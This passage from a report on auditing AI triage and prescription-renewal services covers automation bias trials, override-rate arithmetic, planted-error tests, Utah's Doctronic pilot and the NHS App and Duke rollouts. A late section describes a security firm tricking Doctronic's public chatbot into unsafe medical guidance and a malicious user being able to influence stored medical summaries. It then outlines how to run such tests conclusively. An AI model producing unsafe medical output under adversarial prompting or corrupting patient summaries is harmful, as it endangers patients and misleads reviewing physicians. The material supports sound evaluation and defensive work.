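Rejecting a decision without giving a reason repaired hardly more errors than doing nothing. Corrections with reasons repaired most errors but also led to new problems more often than rejection alone, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended with the error gone, a defensible next decision and no new serious problem.

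The researchers suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new evidence had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a plain rejection. These claims account for roughly a third of the increase in new problems, so most of it has some other cause. Part of the increase may come from how new problems were counted. Raters will presumably attribute a related problem to the original error if that error persists, so a problem is more likely to be counted as new once the original error is gone.

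The overseer itself was only modestly reliable. The clinicians confirmed that the original decision was wrong in 84 of the 150 cases, so the overseer may have corrected many decisions that were fine. They judged 72% of the corrections clinically valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk. In the 84 confirmed cases, corrections still led to more new problems than rejections did, by 11 points.

A triage nurse who disagrees with the software usually sets the urgency herself. Whether the software interprets her reasons correctly matters if an agent keeps working on the case, but may not matter otherwise. For example, if a nurse changes "see a doctor within 48 hours" to "emergency department now", the agent may still send a reminder about Wednesday's appointment. An auditor should therefore follow overridden cases to the end and check that every later message and booking fits the nurse's decision.

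### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Human reviewers have a different weakness, automation bias. The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing each doctor's group.

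Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the advice on the other three helped both groups equally, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 percentage points.

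The comparison group received correct advice on those same cases, and no group worked without AI. The 14-point loss therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice, and the trial can't show how much of it is automation bias. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since every doctor had taken it, but it does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them from bad advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives the enrolment as 50 doctors, and the abstract with the results does not explain the discrepancy.

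*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. Again, three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic light for each case that showed how three other language models rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is itself AI advice, so if all the models make the same mistake, it will turn green and presumably make the doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

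Explanations and sources do not reliably protect reviewers from wrong AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the software showed visual explanations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). Some may have approved the citation because the answer had already convinced them, but the result still gives vendors reason not to treat a cited source or a written rationale as a safeguard.

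Experience probably gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice, but the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A review of this research, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. *AISIM* found no significant difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and specialists, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

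These experiments may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the advice was wrong far more often than a usable product's would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers concluded that in 12 of those, a pathologist made an error by adopting the AI's answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot, and so no sign that doctors copied its assessments. But nobody planted errors in that trial, so it can't show what the doctors would have done with a dangerous assessment. Chen and colleagues cite a worse result from primary care in Africa, where 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical record.

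These studies all concern diagnosis or treatment. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) comes closer to triage staff, because 59 of its 68 participants were registered nurses. The nurses accepted or rejected AI recommendations in 21 written cases, but this was a pilot study and they had no queue of patients waiting. A vendor who relies on triage nurses to catch errors should measure how often they notice a wrong urgency rating during a busy shift, which remains unknown.

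### Override rates and review times

The override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change, is the easiest figure for vendors to supply. It depends on the share of decisions that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct (*c*), and the share of right decisions that they change (*w*).

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Very different services can therefore have the same override rate, as these three hypothetical ones do.

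| Service | Wrong before review | What reviewers do | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | Correct every error | 3% | 0% |
| B | 10% | Correct 30% of errors | 3% | 7% |
| C | 3% | Correct no errors and spoil 3 right decisions in every 97 | 3% | 6% |

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that reviewers are inattentive, and a high one may mean that the system is poor or that reviewers distrust good advice. The same uncertainty applies to the Connecticut nurses who often agreed with TriageGO and to the physicians who sign off on prescriptions in Utah's trial of the AI service Doctronic.

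Review time can disprove a claim of careful review but can't prove one. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a nurse who approves a 600-word conversation after eight seconds has not read it. A nurse who takes three minutes may have read every word or been interrupted. Because a few very long reviews can offset hundreds of instant approvals in an average, an auditor should look at the shortest times and compare them with the length of the case. The auditor should also check the number of cases per shift. A nurse who approves 400 cases in eight hours has at most 72 seconds for each on average.

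Auditors learn more when reviewers record their own rating before they see the system's, as suggested earlier for studies of triage nurses. Judging first may also make reviewers more independent. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. However, every case then takes as long as it would without the software, so a service may want to do this only for a random sample.

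### Planted errors

A planted-error test measures *c* directly. The service inserts cases with a wrong recommendation into the reviewers' normal queue and counts how many they correct. The cases should come from closed records or invented patients, and the software must prevent any advice or booking from leaving the system, so that a missed error can't hurt anyone. The errors should resemble those that earlier audits found, because a reviewer who catches an obvious error may still miss a woman's heart attack that the software mistook for heartburn.

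An audit needs enough planted errors to estimate the reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers correct 18 of 30, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. If they correct 120 of 200, it runs from about 53% to 67%. The planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who find something wrong in every second case will become suspicious. In the example at the start of this report, the system missed 10 emergencies among the 7,850 contacts it did not flag, about one in 785. Collecting 200 planted errors while keeping them rare takes months, so most services will have to compromise between number and rarity.

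The test also needs correct recommendations that look doubtful, such as an emergency alarm for a young patient with vague symptoms. Otherwise, a reviewer who changes everything would get a perfect score. Even a good test does not measure how often the system is wrong in practice. To measure this, the service needs an error audit like the one suggested for Noora Health, which must include cases that reviewers approved without changes. The audit would support a claim that human review makes the service safer if it were combined with the override rate and the planted-error results for the same period and software version.

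### Emergencies left after human review

In the example from the start of this report, the system flagged 190 of 200 emergencies and missed 10. If reviewers catch 60% of the misses, 4 remain. But reviewers can also cancel correct alarms, which outnumber the misses 19 to 1.

| Correct alarms that reviewers cancel | Emergencies lost this way | Emergencies missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 |
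| 2% | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 19 | 23 |

Without review, the service misses 10 of the 200 emergencies. Reviewers catch 60% of those misses, or 6, so review reduces the number of missed emergencies only if they cancel fewer than 6 of the 190 correct alarms, or about 3.2%. With a more accurate system, reviewers have less room for error. If the system flagged 198 of the 200 emergencies and reviewers still caught 60% of the misses, review would increase the number of missed emergencies once reviewers cancelled more than 0.6% of the correct alarms.

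Reviewers have reason to cancel alarms, since 91% of this system's alarms are false. They may also distrust software in general. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It also reports that where AI alone performed better than people, having a person check its work made the results worse. Cancelling false alarms is still valuable because it frees nurses for patients who need them. A service could keep most of that benefit by requiring a second nurse to agree before anyone cancels an alarm.

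The 60% also depends on reviewers reading the contacts that the system did not flag. At one minute each, reviewers need about 131 hours to read all 7,850, and they find 6 emergencies, or roughly one for every 22 hours of work. A service may save this time by showing its nurses only the alarms. The nurses then catch none of the system's 10 misses, and every correct alarm they cancel adds another missed emergency.

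## Doctronic in Utah: security testing and staged physician sign-off

Around the start of 2026, Doctronic, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI agent renews prescriptions. The pilot raises the question of when a human reviewer can stop approving every decision. Renewing prescriptions is not triage, but any triage service with a human reviewer may face the same question. Utah has published the pilot's terms and some of its results, so outsiders can see what Doctronic has to show before its physicians stop approving every renewal.

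### Who approves what

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends for 12 months the state's legal rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The office, the company and the state's licensing division signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent looks up the prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew range from vitamin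 D to apixaban, a blood thinner.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | After it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals | Monthly |

Only phase one has a human in the loop. In the later phases, a pharmacist still sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician, but presumably does not see the patient's answers.

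According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol for the AI. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. From phase two onwards, a physician's name on a prescription is not evidence that a physician looked at the case first, so an auditor would need the time of the approval.

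Each month, Doctronic has to report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of them physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It also has to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. The agreement requires a log of "every decision point" but does not list the fields the log must contain. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

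The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the pilot only once the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That safety argument will no longer apply in its present form once phase two begins, because the review will then come after the prescription. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence supports them.

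### Where the pilot stands

Physicians were still reviewing prescriptions after the launch, although early press reports gave the impression that they were no longer involved. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described AI renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", but it also mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation. In July, AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill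 pilot program in Utah*.

The original 12 months ended in October. The office can extend the agreement, but its FAQ, as of 24 October, does not say whether it has. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported only that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest and dropped two drugs. It is therefore unclear whether the pilot is still running in December 2026 and whether any drug has reached phase two.

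The two drugs are butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The office gives no reason for removing them. But butalbital can cause dependence and flecainide can trigger dangerous heart rhythms, so it is surprising that both passed the review before launch.

The office has also tightened the rule for leaving phase one. The original agreement counted 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they took. Now each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office has to approve the move. This is an improvement because, if one renewal in 50 were for a blood thinner, the old rule could have ended prior approval for blood thinners after physicians had checked about five. Even if all five were correct, that would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%.

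Accounts of phase two conflict. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If Fierce Healthcare is right, most patients would have no physician review either before or after their renewal.

### What 91% agreement means

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises results from the first five months, which the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI passed to a physician did not need one, which is roughly equivalent to over-triage in a triage service.

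Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 84% to 96% with 100 recommendations, and about 89% to 93% with 1,000.

A higher agreement rate of 97% has also been reported. It counts cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate, with the second reviewing the case when the first wanted more information. This rule can only raise the agreement rate, because no second opinions are reported for renewals the first physician approved. If a second physician would have objected to 3% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 88% of the recommended renewals (0.91 × 0.97).

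In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Measuring how often clinicians agree with each other would require two of them to judge the same random sample of cases independently. The second opinions described above cover only disputed cases, so they cannot be used to calculate that rate.

The reviewing physicians are Doctronic's employees, as MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* points out. They also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. They judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician would probably have approved the renewal too, and the case would have counted as agreement. Access to the patient's health record would help catch such omissions. In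 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes.

Doctronic has also sent the office analyses of the cases in which its physicians and the AI disagreed. It used a published scale, and the ratings were "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but the update, which the office wrote after two monthly reports, does not say how many disagreements there were or how many received each rating. Three minor-to-moderate cases among 30 renewals would be a different result from three among 3,000, so a reader needs those counts as well as the numbers of requests and recommended renewals. The reader also needs to know who employed the people who assigned the ratings.

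The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. In phase one, this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician could stop a dangerous renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The number of dangerous renewals that physicians stopped would be better evidence. In later phases, reports will depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with the renewal. Phoning a random sample of patients, as Noora Health could do with its families, would uncover some unreported cases.

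The state seems to recognise that it should not rely on the company's figures alone. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has initiated an independent review, and the slides mention outside validation of the data. The most useful review would have outside physicians judge a random sample of cases using each patient's full record, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

### When prior approval can end

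Doctronic's published agreement names the benchmarks for each phase, such as the share of renewals that physicians agree with, but it doesn't give the scores needed to pass. Nobody outside the negotiations can therefore tell whether 91% is high enough. The office writes in its FAQ that a tool in a clinical pilot ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before its oversight is reduced. Verily, by contrast, set numerical limits for its triage chatbot and reported that the chatbot had missed two of them.

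An agreement rate is also the wrong main criterion, because it gives a harmless request for another blood test the same weight as a renewal that could kill someone. A better rule would limit the share of seriously harmful renewals, but 250 cases are not many for measuring that share. If the AI would make a seriously harmful renewal once in 1,000 times, physicians who checked 250 renewals would have a 78% chance of seeing none. After another 1,000 in phase two, that chance would still be 29%.

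Phase three would be even less likely to reveal such errors quickly. Suppose the service handles 2,000 renewals a month, two of them seriously harmful. A 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two. Over a year, the service would issue 24 such renewals, with a 29% chance that the monthly samples included none of them. Large enough samples can show whether the error rate is rising, but sampling protects only the few patients whose cases are sampled, and only if the physician reaches them in time.

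The results of one phase should also apply to the software used in the next. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations the physicians considered overcautious. This would make business sense and might help patients who run out of medicine while they wait. But a system that approves more renewals will probably approve more wrong ones, and the 91% figure applies to the more cautious system. The agreement's patient counts are not tied to a version of the software. TechTarget quotes the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello on a related danger, "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at the start. The count for the affected drugs should restart after such a change.

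Utah's newer pilots have some stronger safeguards. At Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels, a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. Prescriptions for the next 400 patients are reviewed weekly, after they are issued, and from then on at least 10% are checked each month. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee these reviews, which makes them less dependent on the company. August AI, which scored perfectly on the Mount Sinai emergencies, also has a renewal pilot. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), prescribers will at first review its renewals in advance. The company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce that oversight.

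### A security test of the public chatbot

In January 2026, Mindgard, a London security firm, got Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe medical guidance. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* makes clear that this chatbot was not the Utah agent, although the article's headline suggests that it was.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told MedCity News that the Utah version is "structurally different". He said it can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and software outside the chatbot checks the dose and the drug list, so unsafe chatbot output would not lead to an unsafe prescription. Mindgard's founder replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed. Both statements may be true, so the security of the Utah agent remains an open question.

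Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems and benefits when such findings attract attention, which is a reason to want its results confirmed. Doctronic does not dispute the central result, however. Pavelle accepts that people can prompt a chatbot into writing unsafe text and regards this as a known property of language models, but Doctronic has at least as strong an interest in describing the problem as harmless.

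Mindgard's findings are open to the objection that it tested Doctronic's public chatbot rather than the Utah agent. A similar objection applies to evidence in the company's favour. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's chief executives are among the study's authors, and the AI was diagnosing and treating new complaints, not renewing prescriptions.

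In its update, the office acknowledges that an outside report identified potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It adds that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The claim about hard stops is relevant to security, but the claim about guardrails is mostly about safety, because an attacker is not a typical user.

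### What would make a security test conclusive

Mindgard could hardly have tested the Utah version without Doctronic's help. Users must prove their identity and hold a valid prescription to reach it, and a successful attack could send a real order to a pharmacy. Doctronic would have to give testers a copy of the deployed system with invented patients and a dummy pharmacy. The copy needs the same model version, instructions, drug list and outside checks as the live service, and the state should confirm that they match. Leaving out the outside checks would make the copy look more dangerous than the live service, while adding filters would make it look safer.

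The testers then need to see what the system does, as well as what it writes. For the Utah agent, they would check whether an order reached the dummy pharmacy, for which drug and dose, and whether any case that should have gone to a physician was missing from the queue. They would also check the stored summary, because Axios notes that a malicious user could influence medical summaries within a session. A physician who relies on a false summary may approve a renewal that the software alone could not have issued. With a triage agent, the equivalents would be a changed urgency level, a cancelled transfer to a nurse or a false entry in the patient's record.

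Testers, company and regulator should agree on the scope in writing before the test. Otherwise the company can dismiss any success as unrealistic, and the testers can present any odd reply as a breach. The scope should state what access the attacker has, which results count as a success and how much effort the testers will make. For example, it could count an order for a drug outside the list as a success, but not an offensive sentence. Effort matters most when the testers find nothing, because a report that the system "resisted attack" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a particular attack works once in 100 attempts, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it succeed in 100 attempts and need about 300 to raise that to 95%.

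Repairs also need testing, because a closed support ticket does not show that anyone fixed the problem. Mindgard told Axios that it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January it wrote again that the flaws were still there, and two days later the company's support system closed the ticket again. The original testers should repeat the successful attacks several times on the repaired version, with variations, since a narrow repair may block only the exact attack in the report. They should also run ordinary requests, because a stricter filter might turn away legitimate patients. As with Verily's chatbot, later software changes also need a new test.

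Finally, the testers need the right to publish all their findings, so that the company cannot release only the favorable results. Their report should state the version tested, the agreed scope, the number of attempts and successes, who paid, and the retest results. They can withhold details that would help an attacker. Utah's office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals, and if it published their security reports, hospitals and regulators elsewhere could use them too.

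## The NHS App and Duke Cancer Institute: rollouts based on pilot results

Utah's regulators want a set number of renewals reviewed before Doctronic's physicians can reduce their oversight, whereas England's National Health Service (NHS) has set dates for expanding the AI triage tool in its NHS App. In July 2026, it announced that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all of the app's users by April 2028. In December, Duke Cancer Institute decided to extend the AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites in North Carolina. The main results reported from the two pilots were that fewer people queued on the phone and fewer calls went straight to nurses. These figures measure workload, not safety, and a dangerous mistake by the software can improve both.

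### One practice group in Sussex

NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a tool that asks about symptoms and adapts its questions to the answers. It either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise the case. The outcome may be a GP (general practitioner) appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership in Sussex, which has 23,000 patients across four sites. According to the announcement, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. Stan (2026) pointed out in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that nobody had independently published the 29% figure.

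The announcement does not give the length of the pilot, the number of calls or the number of patients who used the tool. The 29% can't fill that gap, because a small change in the number of calls can shorten a queue a lot. In the simplest mathematical model, with one receptionist and callers who arrive at random, the average number of people waiting is

ρ² / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the receptionist is busy. If ρ is 90%, about 8.1 people are waiting on average. If one caller in 30 switches to the app, ρ falls to 87% and the number waiting falls to about 5.8, a drop of 28%. A real Monday morning is messier, and NHS England may have counted everyone who queued rather than the average number waiting. But the pilot could have produced its headline result with few triage decisions, and so with few chances for anyone to see the tool make a mistake.

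The announcement also does not name the supplier, state the tool's medical device class or report any safety results. Without the supplier's name and the software version, an outsider cannot match the tool to a published test. The description does not make clear whether the tool uses a language model, since a fixed decision tree can also adapt its questions to the answers.

UKNIP, a British news site, reports that clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. The tool can send patients directly to a pharmacy or advise self-care, but UKNIP does not say whether clinicians will review this advice before patients see it. The promise of review covers only the trial, and it leaves unclear whether the first 200,000 patients are part of it and who will review the advice after April 2028. The Royal College of Nursing supports the tool's potential benefits but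 wants qualified professionals to retain the final decision, which would be a stricter rule than review during the trial.

### Duke's nurse line

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in Duke's pilot. This matches the drop of nearly two-thirds that Hughes reported. Ellipsis Health's agent, Sage, collects information from callers and filters out non-clinical requests. This is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

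"Directly" presumably excludes calls that the agent takes first and then passes to a nurse. The fall from 75% to 26% therefore doesn't show how many calls nurses stopped handling, or how many of those were about symptoms.

Yesil warns that fewer calls do not mean safer decisions. He gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. If such a patient called to move an appointment and mentioned feeling a bit hot, the software could treat the call as a scheduling request. Yesil wants hospitals to track whether agents escalate the right patients, but he mentions no such check at Duke in his summary.

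Duke may have checked for urgent calls that the agent missed. Duke University's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* describes a review process that covers safety, fairness and technical performance, and requires a tool to perform well on Duke's own patient data. But Duke has a stake in the result. It is the customer, and Dallas Innovates' *North Texas’ NTT DATA Partners with Duke Health* describes an earlier home-care project that also used Ellipsis Health's agent. If Duke did check for missed urgent calls, publishing its method and counts would be more useful to other hospitals than publishing the projected savings.

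The risks also depend on how much Duke lets the agent do. Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager* describes Sage as a tool for jobs such as health risk assessments and follow-up calls after a hospital stay. Ellipsis Health added real-time symptom assessment in a later release about a partnership with Clearstep, but it is unclear whether Duke uses it. An agent that only separates symptoms from scheduling can put an urgent call among routine ones. If it also assesses symptoms, it can underestimate the urgency of a call it has correctly identified as clinical.

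### How a mistake improves the figures

If Sage treats the feverish patient's call as a scheduling request, no nurse hears about the fever, and the share of calls going directly to nurses falls slightly. Likewise, if the NHS App tells a man with a heart attack to take an antacid, he may not ring his practice that morning, and the phone queue gets shorter. Over-triage also shortens the queue, and an app that sent everyone to the emergency department would empty it.

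Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, because a patient who has just been falsely reassured is likely to be pleased. To catch this, evaluators would have to ask patients again a week later.

Small error rates matter at this scale. If all of Duke's projected savings came from nurses taking fewer five-minute calls, they would take about 86,000 fewer calls a year. If one in 1,000 of those calls was urgent, about 86 cancer patients a year would miss a conversation with a nurse that they needed, and the workload figures would not show it.

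### Four studies of real patients

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) is a review of prospective studies of real patients published between January 2015 and November 2025. Only four studies qualified from more than 1,400 records screened, and all four tested fixed rules or decision trees. If the NHS tool uses a language model, these studies provide little evidence about it.

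The review gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies counted different errors.

| Tool | What counted as an error | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | The tool gave a less urgent rating than a nurse did | 151 of 877 (17.2%) |
| COVID-19 self-triage tool, United States | The tool had not rated a patient as an emergency, but the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
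| "Should I see a doctor?", Netherlands | The app advised against calling a doctor, but a telephone nurse advised it | 14 of 126 (11%) |
| Prototype symptom checker, Canada | The tool missed an urgent case in a way that could have caused harm | 9 of 581 (2%) |

Most of the gap between the highest and lowest rates disappears under a common definition. The Finnish researchers also counted a narrower error, in which the nurse considered a case urgent and Omaolo rated it as non-urgent or suitable for self-care. That happened in 21 of 877 cases, or 2.4%, close to the Canadian figure. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise Omaolo as 97.6% safe, even though it under-triaged 17.2% of the same patients under the broader definition.

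Pooling the studies does not help much. Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of them and estimated an under-triage rate of 5.0%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 92%, which excludes almost no possible rate. When they recalculated the results using one threshold (whether the patient needed a professional at all), the estimate was 5.9%, with an interval of 0.8% to 32.6%. They called the pooled estimates exploratory and judged all three studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how patients came to be included. In the Dutch study, for example, only 126 of 4,456 respondents had a nurse's assessment to compare with the app's advice.

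No study reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool, but the review also lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. The Finnish researchers did examine their 21 worst disagreements and found that none had compromised a patient's safety, and none of the 14 Dutch errors involved life-threatening symptoms. But the Finnish patients were at walk-in health centres where a nurse assessed them, and the Canadian patients used a tablet in a waiting room, so bad advice was unlikely to harm them before they saw a professional. Someone using the NHS App alone at home does not have that protection.

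The three pooled studies did not measure rare harm, and with 1,303 patients in total, they were also too small to detect it. If a tool seriously harmed one user in 5,000, a sample of that size would have a 77% chance of containing no such case. At that rate, about 40 of 200,000 people who each used the tool once would be seriously harmed.

Newer evidence on language models has the same limit. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients who talked to AMIE, a Google chatbot, before an urgent appointment they had already booked. Clinicians watched for danger and never had to stop a conversation, but with 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. AMIE also only took histories and suggested diagnoses. It did not decide who needed an appointment.

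Evidence is scarce even though AI triage has had many users. Alamoudi and colleagues mention that Rwanda's national Babyl service provided nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, about 3,000 times the number of patients in the pooled analysis.

None of the four studies checked whether a tool was less accurate for some groups of patients than for others either, although two had collected enough information to do so. This matters for an app meant for a whole country. According to UKNIP, Dennis Reed of the campaign group Silver Voices has cautioned that people who are in pain or confused might misreport their symptoms. A tool could be accurate on average and still regularly fail such patients, and a study that reports only the average would not show this.

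### What happened to the patients afterwards

The best way to find missed emergencies is to follow the patients the software rated low-urgency. England is well placed to do this because general practices and hospitals identify each patient by the same NHS number. The app would store the time, the software version and the first advice the patient saw. Analysts would then match these records with emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths over, say, the next seven days. Clinicians would read the files of patients who were admitted or died, to judge whether the original complaint was the cause and whether the advice was reasonable given what the patient had reported.

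Each of the three outcomes has a different weakness. Emergency visits are common, but they depend partly on the advice. A patient who follows bad advice to stay at home makes no visit, so an analyst who looks only at visits will count the advice as correct. The American study in the table has this problem. Admissions are better evidence, because a hospital doctor has judged the patient ill enough to stay. Deaths leave no doubt about severity, but they are rare.

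The length of the follow-up matters too. A 24-hour window, used in an earlier study of a children's hospital advice line, will catch most heart attacks but may miss infections that worsen over several days. A month-long window would catch more of these infections but would also include many admissions unrelated to the original complaint.

Some patients will deteriorate after good advice, so the analysts also need a comparison group. In this invented example, the app and practice staff each give low-urgency advice to 100,000 similar patients, and both outcomes are 20% more common after the app's advice.

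| Outcome within seven days | After staff advice | After app advice | Chance of a gap this large if both are equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 500 | 600 | Under 1% |
| Death | 10 | 12 | Over 80% |

The increase in admissions would be clearly detectable, but the increase in deaths would not. A study would need about 4.3 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in deaths at these rates, so reading individual files will be more useful for deaths than comparing rates.

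Similar patients are hard to find for a comparison. People who use an app are probably younger and healthier than people who ring the practice, so simply comparing the two groups would make the app look better than it is. Comparing all the patients of practices that have the tool with all those of practices still waiting for it would be fairer. If NHS England chose at random the order in which practices get the tool, the rollout would become a stepped-wedge trial of the kind that suits emergency departments. The first year may be too small for this, since 200,000 patients would make up only about nine practice groups the size of Wealden Ridge. The expansion after that would be large enough, but no comparison group will remain once every practice has the tool in April 2028.

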